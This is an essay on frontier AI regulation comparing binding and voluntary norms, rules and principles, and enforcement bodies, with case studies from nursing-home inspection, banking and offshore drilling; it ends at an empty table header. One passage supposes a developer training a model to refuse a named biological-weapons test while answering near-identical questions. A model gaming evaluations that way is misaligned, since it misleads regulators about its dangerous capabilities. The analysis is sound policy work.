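# Hard rules and soft principles for frontier AI, and which bodies should enforce them

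## What do hard, soft, rule and principle mean for frontier AI?

Frontier AI commonly refers to general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. Only a few companies build these systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The dangers that official documents mention most often are models helping with cyberattacks, models helping with biological or chemical weapons, and models getting into computer systems their developers never meant them to access. Legislatures, governments, international organisations and the developers themselves have responded with a large, disorganised set of norms. A norm is any statement of what someone ought to do. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, and California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act in 2025. The US federal government has worked mostly through executive orders and company promises.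 Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* lists Australia and India among the states that still rely mainly on voluntary frameworks.

Whether a norm legally binds a company is a separate question from how much detail the norm contains. People often merge the two by describing the choice among such norms as one between "hard rules" and "soft principles".

### Whether a norm binds, and how detailed it is

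A hard norm, or hard law, legally binds those it addresses. A company that violates one has broken the law, even if nobody ever does anything about it. A soft norm offers guidance without legal force, as a pledge, a guideline or a voluntary code does. Pasqua's examples for AI include the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which more than 40 countries have endorsed, and ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard of 2023 on how organisations should manage AI. (A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body, voluntary unless a law adopts it.)

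Definitions of soft law differ. Pasqua defines it by its lack of binding force, while Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines it as a program that creates expectations "not directly enforceable by the government". The two definitions usually give the same result, but a statute that binds a company and that no official or court can enforce is hard law under Pasqua's definition and soft law under Brookings'. Pasqua's definition is more useful for frontier AI because it leaves enforcement as a separate question.

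Soft norms can include some means of enforcement. The Brookings article reports on a database of 634 soft-law programs for AI from 2001 to 2019, of which about 30% publicly mentioned some mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee or an internal procedure. Those programs predate today's frontier pledges, so the percentage does not describe current practice.

Rules and principles differ in how much detail they specify. A rule sets out in advance, and in detail, what a company must do or avoid, while a principle states an aim or a quality of conduct and leaves someone to judge later how it applies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. Its principle is "AI systems should be safe and secure". Its rule would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in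 which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its behaviour. The paper treats rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and most real requirements fall somewhere between these two examples. The example principle would be binding if a legislature enacted it, even though it says "should".

US lawyers call a principle a "standard", which can be confused with a technical standard. In their usual example, "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. A legislature sets the speed limit beforehand, while a court decides afterwards whether someone drove recklessly, considering the particular driver, road and weather.

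A vague norm can be stricter than a precise one. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives an example. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. Telling them to drive slowly then brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. The same could happen with AI. A law that names one test, which every developer already runs, is very precise but requires nothing new, whereas a broad duty to reduce serious risks may require a great deal of work from a company.

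### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, found that they needed three dimensions, not two, to describe how international agreements differ. Obligation is how far a commitment is legally binding, and so subject to the procedures and arguments of a legal system. Precision is how unambiguously the commitment defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party to interpret and apply the commitment, settle disputes about it, and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

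Obligation comes in degrees. The strongest form is an unconditional duty in a text whose makers plainly meant it to bind. Below that, in descending order, are duties with escape clauses, duties merely to "endeavor" to do something, recommendations, and texts whose makers expressly deny any intention to be bound. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page text that executives of six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It ranks near the bottom because, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains, the signatories agreed to it voluntarily. They may still feel morally bound by it, but Abbott and colleagues hold that legal obligations differ in kind from purely moral ones.

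Delegation is the least familiar of the three dimensions, but it can matter more than the wording. The Sherman Act and the Vienna Convention of 1985 are both binding but vague. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" with little further explanation. The Vienna Convention committed its parties to protect the ozone layer, mostly in general language that urged action rather than specifying it. Abbott and colleagues rank arrangements like the Sherman Act as virtually equal to fully developed law, because courts and agencies have had the authority to interpret the words and have built up a body of precedent. They rank the Vienna Convention well below, because it had no independent institution to do this. Without such an institution, they observe, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves.

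If each dimension is either high or low, there are eight combinations, and Abbott and colleagues find real examples of all of them. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1963 is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. One combination is rare in its full form, since states almost never give a court-like body real power over a commitment that does not bind them. In such cases they delegate administrative work instead.

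This scheme has left "hard law" with two meanings. In a companion article, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal reserved the term for norms that are binding, precise (or that courts or regulators can make precise) and backed by delegated authority. They called a norm soft law if it was weaker in any of these three respects. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts that definition but reports that many lawyers reject it. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers, for example, argues that law cannot be "more or less binding". Shaffer and Pollack attribute much of the disagreement to people's roles. Judges deciding a case treat a text as either binding or not, while negotiators see a continuum because they can weaken the text in several ways as they draft it.

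Both views are useful, but the judge's works better for classifying norms on frontier AI. If "hard" also implies "detailed", a binding but general duty counts as "soft", which mixes up whether a norm is binding with how detailed it is. A hard norm is therefore a binding one, however precise it is and whoever enforces it.

### The four combinations

Crossing bindingness with detail gives four kinds of norm.

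| | Rule: detail fixed in advance | Principle: application judged later |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard: legally binding** | A statute that places duties on any developer who trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation | The EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| **Soft: not legally binding** | A voluntary scheme in which developers give a government a fixed number of days to examine a model before release | The pledge in the White House accord to have "robust" internal controls |

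A compute threshold is about as rule-like as a norm on AI can be. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a developer can compare its own figure with the one in the statute without exercising judgment. But the threshold determines only who has duties. The duties themselves may be quite general, so a single statute can use a rule to set who is covered and principles to set what they must do. Drafters have long mixed the two. The competition articles of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, prohibited price-fixing by name and, to cover what the drafters could not foresee, also prohibited agreements that distort competition.

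The EU duty falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A provider that ignores the duty breaks the law, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given safeguard counts as mitigation, so someone has to decide.

A voluntary review window reverses the combination. Anyone can tell from the dates whether a developer kept to it, but a developer who did not has broken no law. The nearest real example is slightly looser than the one in the table. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer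 who offered three would still meet the terms. The June terms may not be the latest. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House where officials and leading AI companies tried to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models.

In the accord, the companies undertake to implement "robust internal controls" over what their models can do, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text includes no measure of robustness, and a company that fell short would face no legal penalty under the accord.

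"Hard rules" is the top left cell of the table and "soft principles" is the bottom right. The usual phrase omits binding principles and voluntary rules, and this confuses arguments about regulation. Someone who opposes hard rules because AI changes too fast for detailed requirements is objecting to detail. That objection doesn't apply to a binding duty in general terms, which can remain in force while engineering practice changes. Legislatures are slow to pass any statute, vague or precise, but that is a separate complaint. Someone who dislikes soft principles because nobody can tell whether a company has kept them is objecting to vagueness, which a precise voluntary commitment would address. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mostly with mandatory principles, one of the options the usual phrase omits.

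Norms also move between the cells. They can become harder or more precise, and neither change requires the other. Pasqua traces several requirements of the AI Act to voluntary ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019, a move from soft to hard. Two years after the Vienna Convention, states added the Montreal Protocol, which was also binding but far more precise.

### Who can act against a company, and when

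The table leaves out delegation, so it doesn't show who enforces the rules and principles. Five kinds of body matter for frontier AI, and they have very different powers over companies.

A legislature creates binding duties, attaches penalties to them and gives other bodies the power to apply them. It seldom deals with one company's conduct directly, though it can put pressure on a company by calling its executives to a public hearing. Schuett and colleagues note that US developers made their early voluntary commitments after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House.

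The executive, meaning a president or government with its departments, can command its own officials, but it generally needs a statute to command a company. In Executive Order 14409, for example, Trump instructed agencies to build a process for testing models' cyber capabilities but expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The executive can also prosecute crimes, and it has informal leverage as a large customer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, asks whether the government might use early access to models to impose "soft mandates" on developers who have no formal obligation to it.

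A regulator is an agency that applies a statute day to day. Depending on its powers, it may demand documents, carry out inspections, impose fines, or order a product off the market. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A court acts only when somebody brings a case. It decides what the norm means and whether the company broke it, and can order the company to pay or to stop. A court will hear fewer cases if only a public prosecutor can sue than if anybody who has suffered a loss can.

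Private auditors have the least power of the five. They examine a company's systems, usually because the company has hired them, and report what they find. They cannot fine anyone, so a bad report has consequences only if a board, a customer or a regulator acts on it. The accord's signatories promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

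These bodies also differ in when they can step in. Enforcement before harm means checking or stopping a company's conduct before anything goes wrong, for example by refusing a licence or fining a developer for skipping a required test. Enforcement after harm means prosecution, penalties or compensation once there is a victim. Executive Order 14409 includes both. It provides for voluntary government access to models before release, and under it the Attorney General is to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

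Rules and principles differ in when somebody decides what the norm requires. This is easy to confuse with the timing of enforcement, since both involve a "before" and an "after", but rules and principles can each be enforced before or after harm occurs. An official who must judge whether a model is "safe enough" to license applies a principle before any harm, while a jury in a negligence case applies one after the injury. Under a rule, a regulator can fine a developer for missing a filing deadline although nobody was hurt, and a statute can fix the sum a company owes for each customer record it has leaked.

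Acting before harm requires knowledge of the model, most of which the developer holds, and officials may delay a model that would have hurt no one. After harm, the facts are clearer and a claimant has a reason to pursue them. But compensation cannot undo a mass-casualty attack, and the threat of having to pay deters a company less once the damage exceeds everything it owns. Regulators can act before or after harm. Auditors mostly act before it and courts mostly after, although a judge can sometimes order a company to stop before harm occurs.

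Finally, a norm can be binding even if courts won't enforce it. Under the US Constitution, for example, judges treat some matters as "political questions" and leave them to Congress and the president. A more ordinary example is Executive Order 14409, which gives agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 and 60 days but provides that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

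## When does a detailed rule work better than a broad principle?

A rule takes a lot of work to write because someone has to decide in advance what people should do in situations that may never come up. A principle is quick to write, but every company that has to comply with it, and every official or judge who applies it, then has to work out what it requires in the case at hand. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice by comparing the work each requires. A rule is worth writing if it will apply to many similar cases, because the work is done only once. If the cases are rare or very different from each other, much of that work is wasted.

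### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a principle costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. Over n cases, the rule costs 100 + n and the principle costs 10 + 5n. The principle is cheaper for up to 22 cases, when the rule costs 122 and the principle 120. From 23 cases on, the rule is cheaper, starting at 123 against 125.

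This assumes the rule remains suitable. If technology changes so fast that the regulator has to write a new rule, at full cost, after every 20 cases, rules never become cheaper overall than the principle.

| Cases so far | Rule, written once | Principle | Rule, rewritten after every 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| 40 | 140 | 210 | 240 |
| 60 | 160 | 310 | 360 |
| 100 | 200 | 510 | 600 |

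Each version of the rule costs 100 and saves 4 per case, so in the long run the rule is cheaper than the principle only if each version lasts for more than 25 cases. The cost of a revision matters as much as the pace of change. If later versions cost 50 instead of 100, then after 100 cases the rule would have cost 400 and the principle 510, even with a rewrite every 20 cases. This is a reason for a legislature to leave the details to an agency that can amend them cheaply.

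Principles can also become cheaper to apply once courts or officials have decided some cases, because later readers can look up what the principle meant in a similar situation. If the cost of applying the principle fell from 5 to 2 after the first 20 decisions, the rule would not become cheaper overall until the 31st case.

A "case" in this model is any occasion when someone has to decide what the norm requires, whether or not there is a lawsuit. By that definition, it is hard to say whether frontier AI has many cases or few, because there are only a few developers but a single model release can involve hundreds of decisions about tests, safeguards and access. The answer probably varies by requirement. A duty to report serious incidents comes up repeatedly in much the same form, so a rule with a fixed deadline makes sense. The question of whether the safeguards on a new kind of model are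 adequate comes up less often, and last year's answer may not help.

Whether a norm is a rule or a principle also affects what people do. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires, and less likely to follow a principle whose content is settled only after they have acted. This matters most for small firms and individuals, who may guess rather than pay for legal advice. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, so they are less likely to overlook a principle. But a lawyer can't tell a company what a regulator will consider "adequate" if the regulator hasn't thought about it yet.

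Kaplow (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separated two things that a typical rule combines. One is whether the law gets its content before or after people act, and the other is how detailed it is. A speed limit settles one simple question in advance, while a tax code settles thousands. A judge who applies "drive carefully" might weigh a dozen facts about the road and the driver, or might look only at the speed. So rules are often crude and principles subtle in practice, but not by definition.

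### Poor fit, evasion and rare disasters

The worked example covers the cost of making decisions but not whether they are right. For decades, US aviation regulations barred airline pilots from flying after their 60th birthday. The rule was meant to prevent accidents, but it was over-inclusive because it grounded healthy 61-year-olds, and under-inclusive because pilots under 60 can also be unfit to fly.

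A regulator could instead ban pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident. This standard fits the aim almost perfectly, but pilots could not tell from the text whether they were still allowed to work. The regulator could also use a formula that combines age, blood pressure, reaction times and flying record. The formula would fit the aim better than an age limit and be clearer than "unreasonable risk", but airlines would have to collect all the measurements and would sometimes get them wrong. A norm can therefore be too precise as well as too vague. Regulators want norms that are clear, easy to apply and suited to their purpose, but improving one of these qualities often makes another worse.

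Like a cutoff at age 60, a compute threshold for frontier AI misclassifies some cases. It covers a large model that can do nothing dangerous and misses a smaller model with dangerous capabilities.

*Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) suggests ways to reduce this problem without giving up rules. One is to prefer rules that say who is entitled to what and let people adapt the outcome among themselves. With tradable pollution permits, for example, the law fixes the number of permits and firms work out who can cut pollution most cheaply. Another is to let officials and citizens openly soften a rule when it plainly produces a bad result. The first idea is hard to apply to catastrophic risks from AI, since it makes little sense to let a company with a safer model sell another company the right to release a more dangerous one. The second is easier to apply. A regulator could publish a procedure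 for exemptions, and a developer with a large but harmless model could request one.

Some complaints that rules fit poorly rest on an unequal comparison between a simple rule and a principle that a thoughtful judge applies to every relevant fact. A rule with more exceptions would fit better, and a hurried official may apply a principle as crudely as any rule. Kaplow makes this easier to see by separating when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is.

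Rules offer legal certainty, which lets people predict how the law will treat them. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, has generally favoured precision. It has urged agencies to spell out how they decide on immigration status, parole and the certification of foreign workers. Officials make these decisions in large numbers, and an applicant has good reason to object if two officials would treat the same file differently. The cost comparison also favours rules under these conditions. The case for rules is much weaker when they would apply to only a handful of frontier developers.

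However, a precise rule doesn't guarantee predictable enforcement. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, give the example of a speed limit of 60. Police may ignore anyone driving at up to 65, unless the driver is rude to them or they want an excuse to check something else.

Rules can also be easier to evade. Suppose a law requires developers to run one named test for knowledge of biological weapons. A developer could train a model to refuse the questions on that test but still answer slightly different ones. The regulator can add tests once it discovers this, but then the rule gets longer and the developer can look for the next gap. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a "box-ticking attitude", in which a company does what the list says and stops thinking about the danger.

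Principles are harder to evade in this way, but they leave more room for argument. A developer usually knows far better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost and how well it would work. If the law requires only "reasonable" safeguards, the developer has a reason to exaggerate the cost. Once a rule requires that specific safeguard, the developer no longer gains anything by exaggerating.

These considerations all change if a single mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a missed danger costs 10,000 units, and officials miss it in one case out of 100 under one norm and two out of 100 under another. The second norm's misses then cost 100 units more per case on average, while the difference in the cost of applying the norms was only 4. Anyone worried mainly about catastrophe should therefore focus on which kind of norm lets fewer dangers through and give little weight to the cost of writing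 and applying it.

A detailed rule will miss a danger that its drafters did not foresee. A broad principle covers that danger on paper, but a company under pressure to release a model may persuade itself, and then a regulator, that everything is fine. Schuett and colleagues consider principles more suitable where the regulator is unsure what conduct would serve its aim, which is one reason they would start with principles. Where people already understand a danger well, a rule prevents the company from arguing its way out of a precaution. If the stakes are high enough, it may be worth using both, with rules for the known dangers and a general duty for everything else.

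### Do inspectors apply rules more consistently?

The argument from certainty assumes that officials apply precise rules more consistently than vague principles. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, of the Australian National University, tested this assumption by studying nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad principles for homes, which it called "standards", after negotiating with the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups. Staff had to respect residents' dignity, for example, and a home had to provide a "homelike environment". The United States had taken the opposite approach, with more than 500 federal standards by 1986. Reforms that year cut them to 357, but a 1987 statute added many more, and the states had their own. Most American inspectors were supposed to check compliance with over a thousand regulations.

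Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected the Australian principles to fail. The principles embarrassed them when they talked to American regulators, and they doubted that two inspectors could ever agree on whether a home was homelike. They measured this agreement as reliability, which is how consistently different inspectors reach the same result. A reliable result can still lack validity, which means it isn't true. For example, a ruler marked "12 inches" that is really 13 inches long gives the same wrong answer every time.

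For the Australian study, the researchers sampled 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, only one of which refused to take part. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three, and the two sides were not allowed to discuss the principles during the visit. Each side then rated the home "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" on each of the 31 principles. On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. When the researchers added up each home's ratings into a total score, the reliability coefficient between the two sides was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

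They set these results beside three American studies, in which pairs of inspection teams visited the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | Sample of 50 | Government team and independent nurse, same visit | 0.93 on total scores |
| Wisconsin | 20 | State team and federal team, about a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of 437 violations |
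| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | State team and independent team, same time | Both teams cited 58% of violations |
| Tennessee | 21 | Two state teams, a day apart | Second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |

In Tennessee the second team found twice as many violations as the first, and in Wisconsin the number also rose sharply. The delay between visits might explain some of the disagreement between American teams, but homes that used the time to fix problems should have had fewer violations on the second visit. The study in New York and Massachusetts had no delay and found much closer agreement, though it covered only 13 homes.

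The figures in the last column don't measure the same thing, so the gap between the countries is smaller than it looks. The American percentages count only violations, while the Australian score also includes every principle that both sides thought the home had met. Suppose two teams check the same home against 500 regulations, and each cites 20, including 5 that both cite. They agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%, but both cited only 5 of the 35 regulations that either team cited, or 14%.

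Braithwaite and Braithwaite anticipated part of this objection. They checked whether the Australian raters agreed mainly because most homes passed, and found that this wasn't the reason. On 12 of the 31 principles, fewer than half of the homes passed, and the nurse was no more likely to agree with the team on a pass than on a failure. Australian inspections therefore probably really were more consistent, although we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

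Some evidence from the United States also counts against the idea that Australians are simply better at inspecting. In an earlier Wisconsin project, professionals rated nine homes on only 11 criteria and achieved an average reliability of 0.78, so American raters could be fairly consistent with a short list. Their ratings had hardly any connection with the number of violations that government inspectors had found.

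The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the Australian study. They compared each team's ratings with those of one nurse rather than a second team, though they thought this would, if anything, reduce agreement. More seriously, they compared inspectors only with others in the same state, and their fieldwork convinced them that inspectors in different states often applied the principles differently.

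### Why a thousand regulations did not help

Between 1988 and 1993 the researchers watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. They concluded that no team could check a thousand regulations in one visit, and that American inspectors coped by forgetting most of them. One inspector from the Midwest said that colleagues used about 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. Which regulations a team checked depended partly on who was on it. One home's administrator said that nurses found nursing problems and pharmacists found pharmacy problems.

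The food problems at one home looked so bad that the inspectors didn't have time to investigate them properly before their deadline. So they marked every dietary regulation as met and arranged for a dietician to come two weeks later. The dietician found that the home was violating a great many of the regulations.

The long list also increased inspectors' discretion, which legislators had meant it to reduce. Inspectors usually formed a general view of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation that fitted it. They could cite the same problem under one, two or three regulations, and that choice could determine whether a home faced serious consequences. Some admitted that they chose according to how bad they thought the home was overall, or how hard its managers had been trying.

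Australian teams could discuss all 31 principles one by one. They listed the good and bad evidence on each, went back for more information when they needed it, and explained their ratings to the home's managers. If a home appealed against enforcement, a review panel saw the worksheets. Even 31 principles took a lot of work. Until 1990 teams had to justify every rating in writing, and some reports ran to more than 50 pages. After that they wrote a statement on each of seven broader objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages.

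The American system was also easier to satisfy on paper. Protocols specified exactly what evidence inspectors should collect, so managers knew what to prepare. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, a home could wheel sleeping residents into the room. One administrator told the researchers, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a later book on Australia, Britain and the United States, calls this "ritualism", in which people go through the motions that a regulator requires but lose interest in the purpose.

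Protocols sometimes discouraged inspectors from finding the truth. In a study in New York, inspectors following a protocol had to judge from the medical chart whether a resident's pressure sore was improving. One inspector also watched staff treating the resident and discovered that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as a mistake because the inspector had gone beyond the protocol.

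Other inspectors ignored rules when enforcing them would have done harm. In Chicago, one found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. The inspector allowed the arrangement but warned the managers that a colleague might not. The rule was clear, but its enforcement was unpredictable because it fitted the situation so badly.

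This system grew without an overall plan, from requests that were each reasonable. The industry complained that broad standards let inspectors treat similar homes differently. Consumer groups and lawyers thought vague standards would not hold up in court, and scientists wanted everybody to measure the same things in the same way. Legislators agreed with all of them and split each broad standard into narrower ones, which they later split again. The narrower standards still seemed vague to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, because dividing one vague term often produced three more.

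### How far the nursing-home evidence applies to AI

The study is good evidence that more detail does not always make enforcement more consistent, but weaker evidence against rules as such. The American regulations were more detailed and far more numerous than the Australian ones, and many of the problems came from their number. A law with ten clear rules for frontier AI developers would not overwhelm an inspector in this way. The list of requirements should probably be short, whether they are rules or principles.

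Principles are also easier to apply to nursing homes than to AI companies. Inspectors see the same problems in many homes. Many of them are nurses, so they share a professional idea of good care, and they can ask residents whether they like the food. A person checking a frontier model has seen few similar models, has no settled professional view yet of what a safe one looks like, and cannot ask the people a future cyberattack would harm whether the safeguards were adequate.

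Having only a few firms might make it easier for them to reach a shared understanding of what a principle means. The Australian principles worked partly because people in the industry understood them in the same way. Nearly all directors of nursing (93%) had attended a course on them, and when 410 directors rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings on average. A regulator could bring together the technical staff of every frontier developer much more easily than the managers of every nursing home in Australia.

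But such a small group could reach the wrong consensus. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought that principles need a community that cares about the issue and argues about it, including consumer advocates, and that without one they lead to "unchecked domination". If almost all the experts on frontier models work for the developers, a shared understanding of "adequate safeguards" may be only the developers' understanding. The researchers also described the Australian success as limited to one small field and a very short period. They did not test whether principles keep working as technology changes, although people mainly argue for using principles on AI because they expect them to do so.

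### Hospitals, banks and oil platforms

Even people who agree on the aim and know the same industry can disagree about rules. The Health Foundation, a British charity, compares two reports on patient safety, one by the barrister Robert Francis and the other by a group under Donald Berwick, a clinician and safety expert. Both wanted hospitals to put patient safety above everything else. Francis considered it vital to have easily accessible rules that set minimum standards and are vigorously enforced. The Berwick report took a very different view of what rules could contribute to such a culture. The disagreement suggests, though it doesn't prove, that people's professions may influence which kind of norm they trust, and the same may be true of the lawyers and engineers who advise on AI.

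Banking resembles frontier AI more closely, because in both, a few large firms matter most and keep inventing new products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted "principles-based regulation". The FSA had eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to conduct their business with integrity, as well as a long rulebook. In 2007 customers of Northern Rock queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank the following year. The FSA's own review found that it had not supervised Northern Rock closely enough. The FSA became much more intrusive after the crisis, and two new bodies replaced it in 2013.

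This is better evidence that principles fail if nobody checks what firms are doing than that principles fail in general, as critics often claim. The crisis also hit the United States, where financial regulators relied more heavily on rules, and detailed international rules on bank capital did not prevent it. We can't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of weak supervision by looking at a single crisis. But the crisis does suggest that a regulator who adopts principles because they are cheap to write may then fail to fund the more expensive work of applying them.

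Offshore oil drilling is closer to frontier AI in another way, since the main worry is a rare disaster. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain required each operator to prepare a "safety case", a document in which the operator identifies its platform's main hazards and argues that it has controlled them. This is a form of management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to study its own risks and plan for them but lets it choose many of the precautions. The United States continued to rely mainly on detailed rules. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a very large oil spill. American regulators then required operators to run safety management systems as well.

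Comparing the two countries doesn't establish that safety cases work and detailed rules don't. Britain changed much more than the form of its rules after Piper Alpha, and the two countries drill in different waters with different equipment. Disasters on this scale are also so rare that several quiet decades could be due partly to luck. Frontier AI will have the same problem. If the worst outcomes are very unlikely in any given year, the absence of a catastrophe will be only weak evidence that regulators chose the right kind of norm.

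They would learn more from near misses and from how well companies' safety arguments stand up to outside scrutiny. A safety case's value depends on how well the official reading it can judge its claims. Offshore regulators can compare an operator's claims with decades of engineering experience of gas leaks and blowouts. A regulator reading a similar document about a new AI model has far less to compare it with, and may have to take much of the developer's argument on trust.

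## Should frontier AI regulation start with principles and move to rules?

Regulators know less about frontier models than the developers do, so any detailed rules they write today may be bad ones. Waiting until they know more is also risky, because developers keep building stronger models. Schuett and colleagues propose that a legislature start now by imposing a few broad duties. Officials would watch closely how developers carry them out, and detailed rules would follow as people learn what works. The proposal was published in 2024 and revised in August 2025, but its evidence runs only to mid-2024. It rests on seven assumptions, some of which look weaker now than they did then.

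### Binding principles under close supervision

The principles that Schuett and colleagues propose would be legally binding, unlike voluntary pledges. The law would require, for example, that developers reduce the risks from their models to an acceptable level. A developer that failed to do so would break the law even if no text had listed the precautions it should have taken. The proposal draws on voluntary pledges mainly for wording. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt policies for managing severe risks, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that legislation could be at least as specific as those commitments.

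Regulators would supervise closely how companies apply the principles, and could demand information and correct a company's practices. They might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new model, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies. Governments would also have to hire people who can tell a convincing safety case from a weak one, which the paper calls urgent. This oversight would apply only to frontier developers, since most AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks. A legislature that adopted the principles without paying for the supervision could repeat Britain's experience with Northern Rock.

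Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to become more rule-based over time, though they don't think regulation always develops in that direction. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. But the US military had developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators. This suggests that the right starting point depends on whether regulators or companies know more about the technology.

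### How specific should each requirement be?

The paper's framework applies to individual requirements rather than whole laws. Policymakers first set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. They consider how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

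Policymakers then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. This depends on who has the expertise and information, who can update the text most easily, whose incentives are soundest, and whether the body that delegates the work can oversee it. Regulations are usually more detailed than legislation, and technical standards are more detailed still. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law, so a voluntary standard can largely determine what a binding duty means. If developers dominate the committee that drafts the standard, they will write much of their own regulation.

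Schuett and colleagues applied the framework to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. They describe the framework as coarse and their placements as uncertain.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract | Developers, with regulators reviewing their policies |
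| Model evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Abstract, even in technical standards | Developers |
| Reporting information about models and incidents | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Regulators for software, with more left to standards bodies and developers for models |
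| Marks that identify AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government institutes on priorities, researchers on methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set targets and developers choose methods |
| Checks on training data | Abstract | Mostly developers |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a fraction of what it cost to train. Security falls in the middle of the range because the study of attacks on AI systems is new, but national security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets from foreign states, and experts have already drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines.

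Vulnerability reporting may need specific rules for some flaws and only general principles for others. Software companies have long run "bug bounty" programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws. These programs have settled norms, such as not suing people who report a flaw and letting them publish it after a set number of days, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. A regulator could copy these norms into a rule. But there may be no known fix for a flaw in a model, and publishing it on a fixed date could then help attackers. The paper therefore calls only for general commitments on such flaws, such as accepting reports, responding promptly where possible and protecting the researchers who make them.

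An earlier set of workshops produced a similar ordering. Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier* concluded in 2023 that governments could already require developers to register their models and report on them. It judged security requirements nearly ready, because existing software standards already included much of what was needed, but considered it too early to prescribe evaluations. It suggested that developers first report which tests they ran, and that the good ones become requirements later. This gives the framework some support, but the support is not fully independent, because OpenAI and Microsoft staff gave the workshops technical help and Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

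### One duty at four levels of detail

A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities can be written in many ways. The first version below follows the most abstract wording in the paper. The second adds the features that Schuett and colleagues suggest for a slightly more specific version. The details of the last two versions, including the numbers, are invented.

| What the developer must do | What this gains | What it loses |
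|---|---|---|
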